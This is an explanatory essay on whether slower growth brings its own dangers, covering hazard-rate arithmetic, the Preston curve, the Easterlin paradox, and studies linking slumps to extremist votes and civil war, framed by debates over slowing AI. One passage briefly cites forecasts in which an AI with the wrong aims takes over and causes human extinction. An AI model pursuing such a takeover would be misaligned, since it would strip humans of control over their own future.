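# Growth versus catastrophe: whether slower technological progress carries its own existential or social risk

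## The claim and the terms it needs

Economic growth is the yearly rise in output per person, adjusted for changes in prices. Over the long run it comes mainly from new technology, which lets people produce more with the same hours of work. Economists, philosophers and technologists disagree about what happens when growth slows or ends. Some hold that weak growth is a serious danger in its own right because it causes deaths, makes politics more hostile and may lower humanity's chance of survival. Others answer that the technology behind growth has also produced nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, so faster growth may bring the next such danger sooner. The dispute matters now because some people propose deliberately slowing the development of artificial intelligence.

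A slogan for the first camp comes from the development economist Paul Collier, whose 2007 book *The Bottom Billion* says that growth is "not a cure-all, but the lack of growth is a kill-all" (quoted in Leonard and Haddad, 2008, *Assessing the Policy Prescriptions in The Bottom Billion*). Collier was writing about poor countries, largely in Africa and central Asia, whose economies stood still while China and India grew fast. He thought that civil conflict, dependence on natural resources, a landlocked position and bad government kept them from growing. In *What the West Can Do for the Bottom Billion* (2007), an extract from the book in The Globalist, he estimated that around a billion people lived in these "stuck" countries, and told the political left that it "has to learn to love growth".

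Sixteen years later, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen quoted Collier's line in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and applied it much more broadly. He wrote that a lack of growth leads a society to "zero-sum thinking, internal fighting, degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". Later in the manifesto he extended the argument to AI, writing that any deceleration of it "will cost lives".

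This claim is very different from Collier's. A country in the bottom billion can grow by adopting vaccines, roads and factory methods that already exist elsewhere, while a country at the technological frontier has much less to copy and depends far more on new inventions. Evidence that growth through adoption saves lives is therefore weak evidence about growth through invention, and almost no evidence about human extinction.

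### Four versions of the claim

People who call the lack of growth deadly may be making any of four claims: that it harms people's welfare, damages politics, prolongs humanity's exposure to danger, or deprives humanity of a great future. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

The welfare claim is that a lack of growth causes avoidable deaths and worse lives. To test it, researchers would compare death rates, poverty and wages in places that grew with those in similar places that did not, and then check that growth itself made the difference, which is hard to do. In the Institute of Development Studies' *Economic Growth, Inequality and Poverty Reduction* (2008), the economists Andy McKay and Andy Sumner welcome Collier's emphasis on growth but point out that public health care, nutrition, immunisation and mothers' education also lengthen lives, and that any of these may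 improve without growth. They add that in some cases in sub-Saharan Africa, Russia and eastern Europe, poverty rose while the economy grew. Leonard and Haddad have a related worry about Collier's method, because comparisons across countries are highly sensitive to data quality.

The columnist John Burn-Murdoch is more confident. In *The shrinking arguments for slowing growth* (2026), he calls the tight link between rising income per person and falling poverty one of the most remarkable findings in economics. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a strong average relation allows exceptions, and a few years of poor growth in one region do not show what a century without growth would do. In rich countries, slow growth may harm people more by holding down pay than by causing early deaths. In *Life, the Universe, and GDP* (2026), the British politician and economist Torsten Bell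 names weak productivity growth as the biggest single cause of Britain's long wage stagnation.

The political claim is that when total income is fixed, politics turns into a fight over shares, because one group can have more only if another has less. Testing this would mean checking whether civil conflict or votes for illiberal parties tend to follow decades of slow growth, and whether people who grew up with little growth are more inclined to see their neighbours' gains as their own losses. Researchers would also have to separate the effects of slow growth from those of inequality and sudden loss, since a family that has just lost its income may react very differently from one whose income has been flat for thirty years.

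Societies can last a very long time without growth. Economic life was stagnant for most of humanity's 300,000 years, as Daniel Susskind notes in an article for the IMF (2024). Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill all expected growth to end in a "stationary state", and hardly anybody spoke of pursuing growth before the 1950s. But people in the stagnant societies struggled for subsistence, so the survival of those societies offers no reassurance about the welfare claim. None of them was a modern democracy whose voters expect to be better off than their parents.

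The exposure claim is about survival. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The *hazard rate* is the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The *cumulative risk*, R, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance that humanity survives indefinitely is e^(−R), which falls as R rises.

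Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate is constant at 0.1% a year. Humanity then has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. At any constant rate above zero, the chance of survival eventually approaches zero. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the hazard summed over all future years is only 0.14, which gives an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely. Survival over the very long run therefore depends mostly on whether the rate falls towards zero, and how soon.

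The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the phrase *time of perils* for an age like the present one. It now refers to the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high today and will later fall to a very low level. Leopold Aschenbrenner built on this hypothesis in *Securing posterity* (2020), an essay in Works in Progress that compares humanity to a ship on a stormy ocean. If the ship stays put, a wave will eventually capsize it, so the crew should head for shore. In his view, growth moves the ship because richer people will pay more for safety, while stagnation would leave the world at a high hazard rate. The economics blog Marginal Revolution recommended the essay under the heading *Stagnation is the real risk*, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since developed the argument in a formal model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

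No one can test the exposure claim directly because humanity has never gone extinct, so the evidence has to come from estimates of present dangers, the record of whether new technologies have removed more risk than they added, and signs that safety spending rises with wealth. As an example of such signs, Aschenbrenner compares the 1918 influenza with the Covid-19 pandemic. American restrictions in 1918 lasted only about a month on average, although that disease was arguably deadlier and killed younger people. He attributes the greater sacrifices of 2020 to greater wealth. The comparison is suggestive, but the two episodes differed in much besides wealth, including medical knowledge and the ease of working from home.

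The effect of delay depends on the kind of risk. *State risk* accrues for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as having nuclear arsenals or having no means of deflecting asteroids. *Transition risk* is the risk taken in the step to a new technology, however long the step lasts. A ten-year delay adds ten years of state risk, but it need not add any transition risk and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare. Someone who thinks most of the danger lies in the step to advanced AI can therefore agree with Aschenbrenner about nuclear arsenals and still want to take that step slowly.

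The last claim, about a forfeited future, is that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, because humanity would remain forever at a fraction of what it could have become. This requires growth to stop for good, and no society has shown that it could keep every later generation from restarting it. The claim also depends on an ethical judgment. A world stuck at today's incomes would still contain billions of people, most of whom would presumably prefer it to extinction, so ranking stagnation with extinction requires giving great weight to future wealth or to people who would never exist. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for discussing the two separately because preventing extinction and collapse is a priority under many more moral theories than preventing stagnation.

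### How slow, and for how long

All four claims depend on how much growth is lost. Growth compounds, so each year's increase also applies to earlier increases. An income that grows at a rate g for t years becomes (1 + g)^t times as large. At 1% a year, income doubles in 70 years and is 2.7 times as large after a century. At 2%, it doubles in 35 years and is 7.2 times as large after a century. The economist Tyler Cowen bases much of his moral case for growth on this arithmetic. According to the notes to a podcast interview, *Tyler Cowen on the Great Stagnation's End*, he thinks that putting compound growth to work now is the most important thing people can do for the future.

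But "slower growth" can describe several quite different paths. The table is for an economy that would otherwise grow at 2% a year, with present income per person set to 1.

| Path | Income after 100 years | Income after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year throughout | 7.2 | 52.5 |
| A recession, then full recovery to the old path | 7.2 | 52.5 |
| No growth for ten years, then 2% again | 5.9 | 43.1 |
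| 1% a year for good | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| No growth ever again | 1 | 1 |

A recession, or slump, can be brutal for those who live through it, but it doesn't affect the distant future if the economy returns to its old path. Some economies never fully recover, and then the slump works like a delay. A ten-year delay leaves every later generation ten years behind and 18% poorer than it would have been. With a permanently lower growth rate, the gap widens from 63% after one century to 86% after two. Only the last row of the table shows a permanent stop.

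*Stagnation* means growth at or near zero for decades or longer, so neither a recession nor a fall in growth from 2% to 1% qualifies. In June 2026 the French economist Thomas Piketty and a team of researchers proposed a deliberate version, in which Western countries would cut their growth per person to between 0 and 0.5% a year for the sake of social justice and the environment. Burn-Murdoch wrote his column against that plan. At 0.5% a year, Western incomes would be about 1.6 times as high after a century.

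Delaying a single technology is a different case, because the rest of the economy keeps growing. Suppose an invention would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, but it arrives ten years late. At any date after it arrives, people are 53% poorer than they would have been without the delay, but they reach each level of income only about eight years later. Both figures describe the same delay, so a campaigner can make it sound ruinous or trivial by choosing which one to quote.

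The survival figures shift just as much. At the constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year used above, ten extra years in a dangerous state add about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, while a permanent stay makes catastrophe all but certain. Writers on AI often apply arguments about permanent stagnation to temporary delays without justifying the step. *The Enemies of Progress*, an opinion piece in From the New World, claims that slowing or stopping AI research "would cause a deadly stagnation" and kill hundreds of thousands of Americans or more. Andreessen offers a connecting step, arguing that technology is the only lasting source of growth because population is falling in rich countries and natural resources are limited. But AI is one technology among many. To get from slower AI research to a stagnant economy, one must show that the other sources of invention have run out, or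 that a temporary pause would become permanent.

Advocates of caution can make the opposite mistake. They may estimate the losses from a pause by assuming it will end on schedule, but governments sometimes keep temporary restrictions for decades.

AI made these distinctions urgent because it may produce a large share of both the growth and the danger. *Transformative AI* is AI able to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a stricter definition, AI that eventually outperforms humans in every economically valuable task. They describe forecasts that range from unprecedented abundance to human extinction after an AI with the wrong aims takes over. In an interview with McDowell (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes economic scenarios that range from AI merely keeping growth at its usual pace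 until the next big innovation to AI bringing endless abundance. If the more extreme forecasts are even possible, slowing AI could forgo more growth than any earlier policy, and so could continuing to develop it if that ended in catastrophe. Governments have begun to consider the problem. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, a minister in Australia's government, gave a lecture on the economics of extinction risk, with one part on advanced AI and another on the relationship between growth and existential risk (Australian Treasury, 2026). By then, proposals to slow the most advanced AI were under serious discussion.

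## What growth has done for health, income and happiness

Two centuries of evidence support the claim that growth improves welfare. Estimates for the period before about 1800 are rough, but they suggest that more than two in five children died before the age of five, life expectancy at birth was around 30 years, and at least three quarters of humanity lived in what economists now call extreme poverty. Today life expectancy is above 70, and fewer than one child in 25 dies before the age of five.

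Much of the improvement is recent. According to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, less than half as many as in 2000. The number of people in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The Bank attributes most of the fall to growth in East and South Asia. The United Nations' *No poverty* gives a slightly higher figure of 826 million, or a tenth of the world's population. Older counts differ because the Bank changed both the poverty line and its income estimates in June 2025, as Our World in Data explains.

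Progress on both fronts has slowed since about 2015. Mahler (2026) reports in *Extreme Poverty* that poverty is falling at its slowest pace in decades. Over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance.

*The Engine of Progress*, an essay on the Progress Forum, credits growth with nearly everything people value in modern life. The timing is consistent with this claim, since health and income rose sharply over the same two centuries. But sewers, vaccines, schools and competent governments also spread during that period, and they may explain some of the gains.

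### The Preston curve

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted life expectancy against national income per person for countries in the 1900s, the 1930s and the 1960s. In each period the points lay along a curve that rose steeply among poor countries and flattened among rich ones. The curve moved up between periods, so a country in the 1960s had a longer life expectancy than a country with the same real income in the 1930s. A country's life expectancy could therefore rise because the country grew richer and moved along the curve, or because the curve itself moved up. Preston calculated that income growth accounted for only 10 to 25% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and that the shift in the curve accounted for the rest.

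A simple equation describes the curve:

e = a + b ln Y

Here e is life expectancy, Y is income per person, and ln is the natural logarithm. Preston (1980), in *Causes and Consequences of Mortality Declines in Less Developed Countries*, estimated b at about 7 from data on 52 populations. At that value, doubling income is associated with 4.8 more years of life expectancy, whether income rises from $500 to $1,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000. The curve looks flat among rich countries because each doubling takes many more dollars. A rise in a shifts the whole curve upward.

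The same data suggested that a family's own income matters much more to its survival than its country's average income, though Preston warned that the estimate was imprecise. If it is right, growth that doesn't raise poor families' incomes does little for their health.

Preston also checked whether the shift came from better schooling and food rather than new medicine. He compared 36 countries around 1940 with 120 around 1970. According to Lutz and Kebede (2018) in *Education and Health*, he found that a 10% rise in national income by itself was associated with about half a year more of life expectancy, and a ten-point rise in the literacy rate with about two years more. Even after he adjusted for income, literacy and nutrition, life expectancy in the less developed countries had shifted up by 8.8 years, according to *Mortality and development revisited*. At half a year for every 10%, incomes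 would have had to rise more than fivefold to produce that gain.

Public health campaigns explain some of the decline in mortality. Malaria eradication in Sri Lanka in 1946 cut the yearly death rate by about 4 per 1,000 people, which was 42% of the island's total decline over the following period. But Preston thought popular accounts overrated such campaigns. In his model of a typical mortality decline, well-known infectious diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria accounted for only about a quarter of the fall. Influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis accounted for a third, and better food and housing make those diseases less deadly, as antibiotics do.

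Later research still finds the curve but disagrees about its cause. *Health income and the Preston Curve* (2022) follows it over 150 years and credits both growth and medical knowledge. Lutz and Kebede suspect that much of the link between income and health exists only because education raises both. In data for 174 countries between 1970 and 2010, they found that average years of schooling tracked life expectancy and child survival better than income did. They also cite surveys from 43 developing countries in which a mother's education mattered more to her baby's survival than the family's wealth.

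Some researchers have studied how people's health changed when governments made pupils stay in school a year longer, which comes closer to an experiment than comparing countries does. Lutz and Kebede set those studies aside, arguing that a year of unwanted schooling would hardly change how anyone thinks. They may be right, but this leaves them relying mostly on correlations, as the case for income often does.

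The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers argued in 1996 that higher income does improve health. They estimated that a 1% rise in income cuts child mortality in developing countries by 0.2 to 0.4%, and on that basis attributed over half a million child deaths in 1990 alone to the poor economic growth of the 1980s. This is among the most direct evidence for Collier's "kill-all". But by the same estimate, growth of 3% a year would reduce child deaths by only 0.6 to 1.2% a year. The worldwide toll has fallen by nearly 3% a year since 2000, so most of that decline must have come from something other than growth.

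### Do the shifts count as growth?

If growth means rising output per person, most of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy didn't come from growth, at least not from growth in the countries where people began living longer. A measles vaccine, for example, costs a few dollars, and giving it to a child barely changes GDP. *The Engine of Progress* defines growth more broadly, to include technology, cooperation, energy and population. In that sense every vaccine is growth, so the claim that growth saves lives is nearly true by definition.

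Preston discussed a more careful version of this point, which he traced to the economist Simon Kuznets among others. Development strengthens governments, speeds the spread of medical techniques between countries and makes scientific advance routine, so separating growth from public health may be artificial. Preston accepted this but still wanted to know whether people lived longer because they could buy more or because of public programmes and new techniques, even if development had made those programmes possible.

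A poor country can gain decades of life expectancy while growing slowly, if others have made the discoveries and its government can put them to use. The demographer John Caldwell studied three poor places that had done this, Sri Lanka, Costa Rica and the Indian state of Kerala, and mainly credited women's education and good local clinics. UNICEF similarly describes most child deaths today as preventable with proven, cheap measures.

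For the world as a whole, however, if Preston's curve shifts because of new knowledge, an end to invention would end the shifts, and countries could gain only by catching up with what was already known. Many still have a lot to gain that way. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) show that life expectancy is still far lower in low-income countries, decades after the main vaccines and antibiotics appeared. So the shifts are better evidence for the value of medical research, and of governments able to use it, than for the value of a higher growth rate.

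### Putting health and income on one scale

GDP leaves out length of life, leisure and inequality. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow's *Beyond GDP?* (2016) combines them by means of a thought experiment. Imagine someone who is about to live a whole life as a random person in some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or when they will die. By what factor, λ, could one multiply everybody's consumption in the United States before this person would be indifferent between the two countries? That factor is the country's consumption-equivalent welfare, and in its simplest form it works out as

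ln λ = u(e − e′)/e′ + ln(c/c′) + (v − v′) − ½(s² − s′²)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, and s is the spread of consumption between people, measured in logarithms. The term u is the value of a year of life in the country to the person living it. Letters with a prime mark are American values.

In 2005, French GDP per person was 67% of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60%. But life expectancy was about 80 in France and 77 in the United States. The French also worked fewer hours (535 a year per person, compared with 877) and shared their consumption more equally. With these differences included, French welfare was 92% of the American level, so the gap in welfare was about a quarter of the gap in GDP per person.

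GDP per person is still a useful guide to welfare. Across the 13 countries that Jones and Klenow examined in most detail, the two had a correlation of 0.98, though the typical country's figures differed by about 35%. Poor countries are usually even further behind in welfare than in income, mainly because people there die younger. Jones and Klenow's welfare measure assumes that a single year's death rates will last a lifetime, so it works poorly for countries in the middle of rapid change. It also depends on the assumed value of a year of life, which matters even more in Jones's analysis of extinction.

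### Does growth make people happier?

Researchers can measure happiness more directly by asking people to rate their own lives. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans as a whole had not grown steadily happier as the country grew richer. His main explanation for this *Easterlin paradox* was that people judge their incomes against other people's. Someone who alone gets a pay rise moves ahead of the neighbours, but when everyone gets one, the standard for a good income rises too.

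The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied with data from many more countries. In *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010) found that satisfaction rises with income about as steeply between countries as between individuals within a country. They concluded that absolute income matters, because people in rich countries would be no happier on average than people in poor ones if only comparison with fellow citizens counted. They also found that happiness rose as countries grew, and they found no income beyond which more money stopped helping. Wolfers, in *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again*, called Easterlin's answer a "mishmash of statistics", and a rejoinder in Brookings' *More on the Easterlin Paradox* argued that the result depends on the question, the countries and the years a researcher picks.

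Easterlin replied that his critics had confused short-term fluctuations with long-term trends. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so it follows income over a few years, but the paradox concerns decades. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, fitted a long-run trend in happiness for each country and compared it with the country's growth rate. They used the World Values Survey for 67 countries, over an average of 27 years, and the Gallup World Poll for 123 countries, over 12 to 15 years. Happiness had not risen significantly more in countries that grew faster.

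That result required leaving some countries out. In 13 formerly communist countries in the longer survey, the happiness records begin around the bottom of the economic collapse or later, so they show a recovery rather than a long-term trend. When Easterlin and O'Connor put these countries back, the link between growth and happiness became significant. There is a good reason to exclude them, but the finding is still sensitive to which data are included. When Easterlin and O'Connor lowered the minimum length of the Gallup records from twelve years to ten, a positive link appeared even without the transition countries. They attribute this to shorter records picking up booms.

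O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, writes that even on the largest estimate, a country would need an extra percentage point of growth for about a hundred years to gain one point of happiness on a scale of roughly ten. But that extra growth would make the country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, so the gain is 0.7 points per doubling of income. Easterlin and O'Connor's preferred estimates imply 500 or 1,000 years per point, which is 0.14 or 0.07 points per doubling.

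Using over 1.5 million Gallup interviews in 158 countries, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) found in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* that doubling one person's income is associated with about 0.3 more points of happiness out of 10, other things equal. The estimated effect of national growth on happiness ranges from almost nothing to more than that of a personal pay rise, depending on which countries and years are studied.

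Oparina and her colleagues also followed countries from 2009 to 2019. In low-income countries, happiness rose significantly with national income. They found no significant rise in high-income countries, whichever controls they used, but the margins of error there were wide enough to include a large benefit or some harm. Before they controlled for social conditions such as health, corruption and having someone to rely on, their central estimate of the link between income and happiness was higher for rich countries than for poor ones. The rich-country estimate fell by more than three quarters once they held those conditions and people's personal circumstances constant. But if growth pays for better health care and more honest government, holding these constant hides part of its effect. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether growth causes better conditions or better conditions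 cause growth.

O'Connor would object that eleven years of annual data still mostly reflect booms and slumps. He also denies that growth reliably raises happiness in poor countries, citing Nigeria, where life satisfaction fell between 1990 and 2012 while income rose severalfold. In India, life satisfaction stayed flat during rapid growth. Easterlin made the same point about China, where real income quadrupled in two decades with no gain in life satisfaction. O'Connor attributes this to rising unemployment and welfare cuts. That explanation leaves open whether growth with secure jobs would have made Chinese people happier.

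Happiness scores from different years may also not be comparable. The Gallup question asks people to place themselves on a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them, and their idea of that life may improve over time. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, tried to correct for this with American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that also asked people where they had stood five years before. Suppose people rate their lives 7 in one survey. Five years later they again answer 7, but remember the earlier time as 6.5. This could mean that the steps have grown by a factor of 7/6.5, so that the new 7 is worth about 7.5 on the old ladder. Repeated over ten five-year periods, a gap of that size would slightly more than double the corrected measure of happiness.

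After correcting for faulty memory, Prati and Senik estimate that American happiness at least doubled over the half-century, while real GDP per person nearly tripled. Their method can also show declines. Ukrainians rated their lives the same on average in 2023 as in 2018, but they remembered 2018 as much better, and the corrected series shows a steep fall after the Russian invasion.

However, small errors of memory compound in the same way as real changes in how people use the ladder. Easterlin's explanation could also still be right, since people may judge their past happiness by how little they owned at the time. Prati and Senik accept that the survey answers could mean either that people became happier and graded more strictly, or that they became harder to please. Flat survey scores are therefore weak evidence that growth did nothing for Americans' happiness, and the corrected scores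 are not much stronger evidence that growth doubled it.

### How little output a decent life needs

Other research starts from what people need and works out how much production that requires. In *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (2020), Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues listed what a decent life requires, including food, clean water, health care, schooling, transport, 15 square metres of living space per person and a phone for everyone over ten. They calculated that the whole world could have this in 2050 on about 15 gigajoules of energy per person a year, under a third of the present average. Total energy use would be about 60% lower than today despite a larger population. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan similarly estimated in *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?* (2024) that decent living for 8.5 billion people would take about 30% of the energy and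 materials the world now uses.

These estimates matter to *post-growth economics*, which studies how to meet human needs without making growth the economy's goal. They show that the world's deprivation does not come from a lack of total output, but they don't show how to end it. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that every country adopts the most efficient buildings, vehicles and appliances, and that people consume almost equal amounts. Most residents of rich countries would have to accept much smaller homes and far less travel, and no electorate has voted for anything close to that.

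Poor countries would still need to build a great deal. According to the World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025), 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and without enormous transfers from abroad, most of them can reach a decent standard of living only if their own economies grow. The Bank says they also need investment in health care, education and institutions.

The objection closest to Preston's work is that such a budget defines a decent life using the knowledge available at the time. A list made in 1900 would have contained no antibiotics or measles vaccine, and a world that had settled for it would have kept losing children to infections that are now easy to prevent or treat. A low-energy economy could still do medical research, but its budget would have to include the universities, laboratories and specialised factories this requires.

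### What one more percentage point buys

A government choosing a policy needs to know what the next percentage point of growth would do, and two centuries of gains can make it look more valuable than it is. Suppose a poor country with an income of $2,000 per person and a rich one with $60,000 both grow at 3% a year for twenty years instead of 2%. Each ends up 22% richer than it would have been.

| Difference after 20 years | Poor country | Rich country |
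|---|---|---|
| Extra income per person, per year | $640 | $19,200 |
| Child deaths avoided per 1,000 births | 3 to 6 | 0.3 at most |
| Gain in happiness out of 10, no controls | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.30) | 0.24 (−0.07 to 0.54) |
| Gain in happiness, social conditions held constant | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) | 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.22) |

The row on deaths uses Pritchett and Summers's estimate, with assumed death rates before age five of 80 per 1,000 children in the poor country and 4 per 1,000 in the rich one. The rows on happiness use Oparina and colleagues' estimates, with approximate 95% ranges in brackets. These figures are all illustrations, not forecasts.

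The difference in child deaths is large and hard to dispute, because a rich country has so few left to prevent. The happiness figures are much less clear. The ranges for the two countries overlap heavily, so they don't establish the common claim that growth stops mattering once a country is rich. If happiness depends on the logarithm of income, an extra 22% raises happiness equally in both countries, but the rich country needs thirty times as many dollars to get it. That is a strong argument for giving money to poor people, but a much weaker one for considering growth in rich countries worthless.

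Growth rates also don't show how steady growth is. O'Connor cites evidence that recessions lower happiness more than equivalent booms raise it. A country that slowed its growth through mass unemployment could therefore suffer much more than the table implies, and one that slowed gently could suffer less.

A bigger gap in the table is that it includes only benefits to the country that grows. When a rich country's laboratories develop a vaccine, children elsewhere live longer too. Studies like those of Oparina and colleagues can't detect this, because they compare countries and filter out whatever improves life everywhere in the same year. Preston's work suggests that these shared improvements produced most of the gain in life expectancy, so comparing national growth rates could miss the largest benefit of growth in the most technologically advanced countries.

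The next shift may not be as large as the last, though. Preston found that eliminating infectious and parasitic diseases would by itself bring life expectancy to 65–70 for men and 70–75 for women, almost regardless of its starting level. Rich countries have already made most of that gain, and their people now die mainly of heart disease, cancer and dementia. How much another percentage point of growth would help with those diseases depends on how much of the extra output goes into research and care, which the growth rate doesn't measure.

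## Whether slow growth breeds conflict and illiberal politics

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that even rich countries need growth because it keeps them tolerant and democratic, though he noted that Americans lived no longer than Koreans or Portuguese, who had less than half their income. In his view, when living standards rise for most people, a society usually becomes more open to minorities and immigrants, fairer to the poor and more attached to democracy. When living standards stop rising, this progress stalls and often reverses, however rich the country already is.

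In his explanation, people can judge their lives by comparing themselves with their own past or with other people. Growth lets almost everyone do better than they did before. Without it, people can only do well compared with others, so they guard their position against anyone who might overtake them. The investor Peter Thiel has drawn a similar political lesson from slow technological progress.

This account is in tension with the Easterlin paradox. If people's standards rise as fast as everyone's incomes, growth should give them little sense of getting ahead. Both ideas could still be right if growth makes people more generous without making them rate their own lives more highly.

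Friedman's main example is the United States from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, when the typical family's income barely outpaced inflation. He links this to renewed hostility to immigrants, the retreat from affirmative action and the spread of anti-government militias. He thinks these trends eased once incomes rose again in the late 1990s, but grants that they had other causes too.

If Friedman is right, markets produce too little growth. A firm deciding whether to invest considers its own profits, but not the tolerance that rising wages may encourage. He concludes that governments should push growth above the rate the market would deliver, as long as the unpriced benefits of growth exceed its unpriced harms. Any added risk of catastrophe would count among the harms.

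The Great Depression is a difficult case for Friedman's thesis. It helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, but in the United States it led to the New Deal, which Friedman regards as progress. He admits the difficulty, according to *Moral consequences of economic growth* (2009), a blogger's review of his book. The blogger thinks unemployment and the fear of it explain Friedman's cases better than growth does.

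### Financial crises and the far right

Most of the evidence concerns sudden slumps, not long periods of slow growth. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 to compare politics before and after major banking crises. Far-right parties, which the researchers could classify reliably only from 1919, won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties made no comparable gains.

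Those averages don't account for anything else that changed. When Funke and colleagues followed each country from the start of a financial recession and adjusted for growth and inflation, the far-right vote rose by about 30% within five years, so a party on 10% of the vote would reach 13%. After the eighth year, they could no longer statistically distinguish the gain from zero.

Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect. Voters also did not shift to the far right in a similar way after severe slumps without a banking crisis, in which output per person fell by 5.8% a year on average. If lost income by itself pushed voters to the far right, these slumps should have done so too. Banking crises may differ because voters resent paying to rescue banks, or because they blame the crisis on people who could have prevented it. The comparison is evidence against a simple link between growth and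 tolerance, but it doesn't cover countries that grow slowly without a crash.

The rise of the Nazis suggests that a government's response to a slump can matter as well. Between 1930 and 1932 the German chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, raised taxes and cut central government spending by 14% after inflation, largely by emergency decree. In *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*, Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2020) compared the depth of the cuts, which varied from place to place, with the Nazi vote in over a hundred cities and a thousand districts across the four elections from 1930 to 1933. One standard deviation more austerity, roughly the gap between an average place and one with deeper cuts than five-sixths of the others, was associated with a Nazi vote share 2 to 5 percentage points higher.

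The link between austerity and Nazi support held up after accounting for the economic downturn and when comparing neighbouring districts across borders. Most of the voters who switched to the Nazis came from Brüning's Centre Party, while the unemployed turned to the communists. The Nazis won over 40% of the vote in March 1933, so austerity explains only part of their success. But the pattern suggests that people who still had something to lose reacted especially strongly to the cuts, and that a different budget might have reduced the political damage from the same slump.

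### Rain, growth and civil war

In poor countries the worry is more about civil war than extremist parties. War also ruins economies, so a correlation between slow growth and war doesn't show which causes the other. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tried to solve this problem with rainfall. Most African farming depended on rain, so dry years lowered incomes, and conflict doesn't affect the weather. They used changes in rainfall to isolate the part of growth that politics didn't cause, then checked whether conflict followed.

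Miguel and colleagues studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, counting any civil conflict that killed at least 25 people in a year. Such conflicts occurred in 27% of country-years. A fall in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of conflict in the following year by over 12 percentage points, or about half. They suggest that young men have less to lose by joining a militia when other work is scarce, and that poor governments lack the armies and roads to stop them. Neither reason involves tolerance or a sense of progress, so the finding could support the view that bad economic years are dangerous even if Friedman's explanation is wrong.

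Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the earlier paper, objected to the use of changes in rainfall. Rain tends to return to its usual level. A drop from one year to the next can mean that the second year was dry, or that the first was unusually wet. Suppose the chance of conflict in year t depends on rainfall, r, in that year and the two years before:

P(t) = α₀ ln r(t) + α₁ ln r(t−1) + α₂ ln r(t−2)

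Now suppose a researcher tries to predict conflict from the latest two yearly changes in rainfall instead. If rainfall is independent from year to year, the estimated effect of the earlier change, from t−2 to t−1, is

b = (α₀ + α₁ − 2α₂)/3

If α₀ and α₁ are both 1 and α₂ is 2, more rain means more conflict in every case. But b is −2/3, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that more rain prevents conflict. When Ciccone used rainfall levels with the original data, he found that conflict was more likely two years after heavy rain, and not significantly more likely after a dry year. In newer data through 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

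Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that people often react to recent changes, so changes in rainfall are a sensible measure. When they repeated their analysis with rainfall levels, a five-point fall in growth raised the risk of conflict by 9.5 points, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.053). Rainfall no longer predicted African growth after 1999, so they think the newer data can't test whether growth affects conflict. They add that studies of smaller areas have linked economic shocks to land invasions in Brazil, rebel recruitment in Burundi and riots in India.

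Those local studies make some link between bad shocks and violence plausible, but the 12-point figure deserves little confidence. Miguel and Satyanath themselves write that results can change from one release of the conflict and rainfall data to the next. The rainfall method also reveals little about stagnation. Average income in these countries was already shrinking by about half a percent a year, but the estimates compare better and worse years within each country, so they can't show the effects of that long decline.

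### Growing up without growth

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) tests the effects of slow growth more directly. Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person's or group's gain tends to be another's loss. In the 1960s the anthropologist George Foster described a similar outlook in rural Mexico. This outlook is close to what Friedman would expect in a society without growth.

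In a survey of about 20,400 Americans, Chinoy and colleagues found that younger people held more zero-sum beliefs than older people. The younger people had grown up after income growth slowed sharply for the poorer half of the population, which could explain the difference, but so could age itself. In four experiments with 2,473 people, *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* found that older people held fewer zero-sum beliefs, partly because they thought more positively and saw resources as less scarce.

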